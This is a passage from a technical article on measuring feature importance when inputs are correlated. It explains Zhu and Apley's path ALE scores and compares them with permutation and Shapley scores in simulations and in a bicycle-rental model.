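Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input test and treated the conditional score as the correct one. Computed from the true formula, that score for x1 is 0.167 if the inputs are independent and 0.033 if x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9. They also tried a score based on the slopes that accumulated local effects (ALE) uses, which gave x1 and x2 the same importance as the three independent inputs with the same coefficient. This result is correct by Zhu and Apley's standard but not by the one Borgonovo and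 colleagues used.

No simulation can settle that disagreement because, as *AICO* (2025) points out, feature importance has no ground truth and several measures can therefore be meaningful. A lender deciding whether it could stop collecting age should refit the model without age. A regulator who wants to know whether the current model uses age should not accept a low score for age that results only from its correlation with income. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* notes that, in genetics, higher scores for correlated markers may even help to locate the relevant gene variant.

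*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) recommends reporting both marginal and conditional results when inputs are strongly correlated. That is sensible, but the marginal result is useful only if the model extrapolates well.

### Path ALE scores

Zhu and Apley wanted a score that avoids extrapolation without shrinking the importance of correlated inputs. They start with the variance of the ALE curve, which measures an input's main effect. In a linear model, this variance equals the squared coefficient times the input's variance, whatever the correlation between inputs. But it misses effects that cancel, so x2 scores zero in Goldstein and colleagues' function, where its slope is −5 for some observations and +5 for others.

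Their path ALE score keeps those opposite effects apart:

1. Compute each case's change in prediction across its bin, as for an ordinary ALE curve with K equally filled bins.
2. Keep the changes separate instead of averaging them.
3. Take one change from each bin and add them up from left to right to form a path. Repeat until every change belongs to a path. With n cases, this gives n/K paths.
4. Shift the paths so that they all equal zero at one bin edge, choosing the edge that makes the variance in the next step smallest.
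5. Compute the variance of the heights over all cases and paths.

The earlier example with f = x1·x2 had six cases in three bins, with changes of 0 and 1 in the first bin, 1 and 2 in the second, and 2 and 3 in the third. One path joins the smaller change from each bin, and the other joins the larger.

| | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 | x1 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower path | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Upper path | 1 | 3 | 6 |
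| ALE curve, before centring | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

If we shift both paths to zero at x1 = 2, their six heights have a variance of 2.89. The ALE curve has a variance of 2.72, so the interaction adds 0.17. In Goldstein and colleagues' function, half the paths slope down and half slope up, which gives x2 a total of 8.3 instead of zero. The method also detects the three-way product x1·x2·x3. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, each has a main-effect score of 0 and a total of 1, although every pair surface is flat.

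The total can never be smaller than the main-effect score. At each value of the input, the average height of the paths equals the ALE curve up to a constant, because the paths together contain every change in every bin. The variance of all the heights is therefore

total score = variance of the ALE curve + average variance of the paths around it

The second term cannot be negative. It is zero only if all the paths coincide, which requires every case near a given value to have the same local effect. The input then has no interactions, and both scores equal the variance of its term in the model.

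### Choosing the paths

The quantile version joins changes by size, so one path contains the smallest change in every bin, the next contains the second smallest, and so on. This is simple and fast, but it exaggerates noise. A random forest's predictions jump slightly even where the true relationship is smooth. If an error lowers one change in each of 40 bins by 0.01, the lowest path includes all 40 errors and ends up 0.4 too low. Errors combined at random would partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.06.

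The connected version joins changes from cases with similar values of the other inputs. With two inputs, it orders the cases in each bin by the other input. With more inputs, it builds a tree:

1. For each of the other inputs, split the cases in every bin at that input's median within the bin.
2. Compare the average change in the two halves of each bin, and add up the absolute differences over the bins.
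3. Keep the split with the largest total, then repeat within each half until each group has one case per bin. Each group forms a path.

The tree therefore tends to split on the inputs that interact most with the one under study.

The choice of paths can matter even without noise. Take f = |x1|·x2 with independent standard normal inputs. The main-effect score of x1 is zero, but its total score is 1 with quantile paths and 0.36 with connected ones. For a case with x2 = 1, the prediction falls as x1 increases to 0 and then rises, and a connected path does the same. A quantile path can rise throughout, because it joins cases with negative x2 on the left to cases with positive x2 on the right. No single case behaves like that, so connected paths are the better default. Zhu and Apley acknowledge that their added interaction term is an imperfect measure of interaction strength.

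### The four-input simulation

Zhu and Apley tested the scores on 10,000 cases with four inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true function was the sum of

- 4x1
- 3.87x2²
- an S-shaped function of x3
- 13.86(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5)

All four terms have the same variance, and x4 has no effect. The correlation is 0.9 between x2 and x3, 0.2 between x1 and x3, and zero for the other pairs. The three fitted models, a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest, each explained about 97% of the variation in cross-validation.

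The table gives the square root of each score, which is in the units of the prediction. The rows for the true formula show what each method would give for a perfect model. The Shapley scores use the marginal value function.

| Score | Model | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected path ALE | True formula | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Connected path ALE | Neural network | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.14 | 0.02 |
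| Connected path ALE | Boosted trees | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 0.04 |
| Connected path ALE | Random forest | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 | 0.04 |
| Permutation | True formula | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 0 |
| Permutation | Neural network | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
| Permutation | Boosted trees | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 | 0.10 |
| Permutation | Random forest | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.15 |
| Shapley | True formula | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0 |
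| Shapley | Neural network | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 0.01 |
| Shapley | Boosted trees | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 0.04 |
| Shapley | Random forest | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.02 |

All three methods work well for the neural network. But permutation and Shapley scores both rank x3 above x2 for the random forest, and the Shapley score ranks x3 first. When Zhu and Apley tested the models on independent inputs, the boosted trees and especially the forest predicted much less accurately than the network, so extrapolation is the likely cause of the forest's rankings.

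Quantile paths also did badly for the forest, scoring x3 at 1.77 instead of 1.15 and the unused x4 at 0.21. The connected version removed most of this inflation.

Although Zhu and Apley designed both the test and the method, the comparison is fairer than it might seem. Permutation and Shapley scores for the forest are wrong even when judged against the same methods' scores in the rows for the true formula. But Zhu and Apley left conditional scores out of the simulation because they consider them unsuitable, and they reported only one typical run.

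They repeated a smaller test 100 times, using neural networks and the earlier function x1 + x2² with 200 cases. The two inputs should have nearly equal scores, but on average the scores differed by 0.05 with connected paths and by 0.13 with Shapley values. In the worst run, the Shapley scores were 0.69 for x1 and 0.005 for x2.

### Bicycle rentals again

Zhu and Apley also scored the ten inputs of their 2025 network, which they fitted to 17,333 hourly records to predict the logarithm of bicycle rentals. The table gives the square roots of the scores for five of the inputs.

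| Input | ALE main effect | Connected path ALE | Permutation | Marginal Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1.23 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.27 |
| Working day | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Feeling temperature | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Quarter | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Holiday | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

Working day ranks fifth of the ten inputs by main effect (0.09) but second by total effect (0.56). The gap reflects its strong interaction with the hour. An analyst who ranked inputs by their ALE curves alone might have overlooked working day.

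The score of 0.56 is less certain than the interaction itself. A working day is any day that is neither a weekend nor a holiday, so it is determined by the day of the week and the holiday input, which the model also uses. Path ALE scores a yes-or-no input by switching it for all the cases, which creates impossible combinations such as Sundays marked as working days. The score depends on these combinations, just as the permutation score does. A conditional permutation score would avoid them but would be zero, because working day has only one possible value once the other two inputs are fixed.

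### Correlated inputs that interact

In the four-input simulation, the two interacting inputs were independent. The next table shows the score of x1 in f = x1·x2 when the inputs are standard normal and correlated. Here f is known exactly, and the permutation scores are halved to make them comparable.

| Quantity | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | 1 | 1.64 |
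| Permutation, halved | 1 | 1.64 |
| Path ALE, either version | 1 | 0.68 |
| Conditional permutation, halved | 1 | 0.36 |

The path ALE score is 1 − ρ²/2, where ρ is the correlation, so it falls as the correlation rises even though the predictions vary more. It falls less than the conditional score, but Zhu and Apley criticise conditional methods for the same kind of shrinkage. Their guarantee that correlation leaves the score unchanged applies only to inputs that do not interact.

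Path ALE needs no more predictions than an ordinary ALE curve. In Zhu and Apley's larger examples, the connected version took two to three seconds per input, compared with 10 to 60 seconds for permutation importance with 50 shuffles and 12 to 40 minutes for Shapley scores. Five shuffles, a common default, would take about a tenth as long as 50, so the time saved over permutation importance can be small if an analyst needs only a few shuffles.

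Even an accurate total does not show the direction of an input's effect. The models f = x1 and f = −x1 give x1 the same score, as do x1·x2 and −x1·x2. If a lender's model has a total of 0.56 for age and a main-effect score of 0.09, a regulator can tell that age interacts with at least one other input, but not which one, or which applicants are worse off because of it. To find out, the regulator would need the pair surfaces, regional curves or individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves for age.
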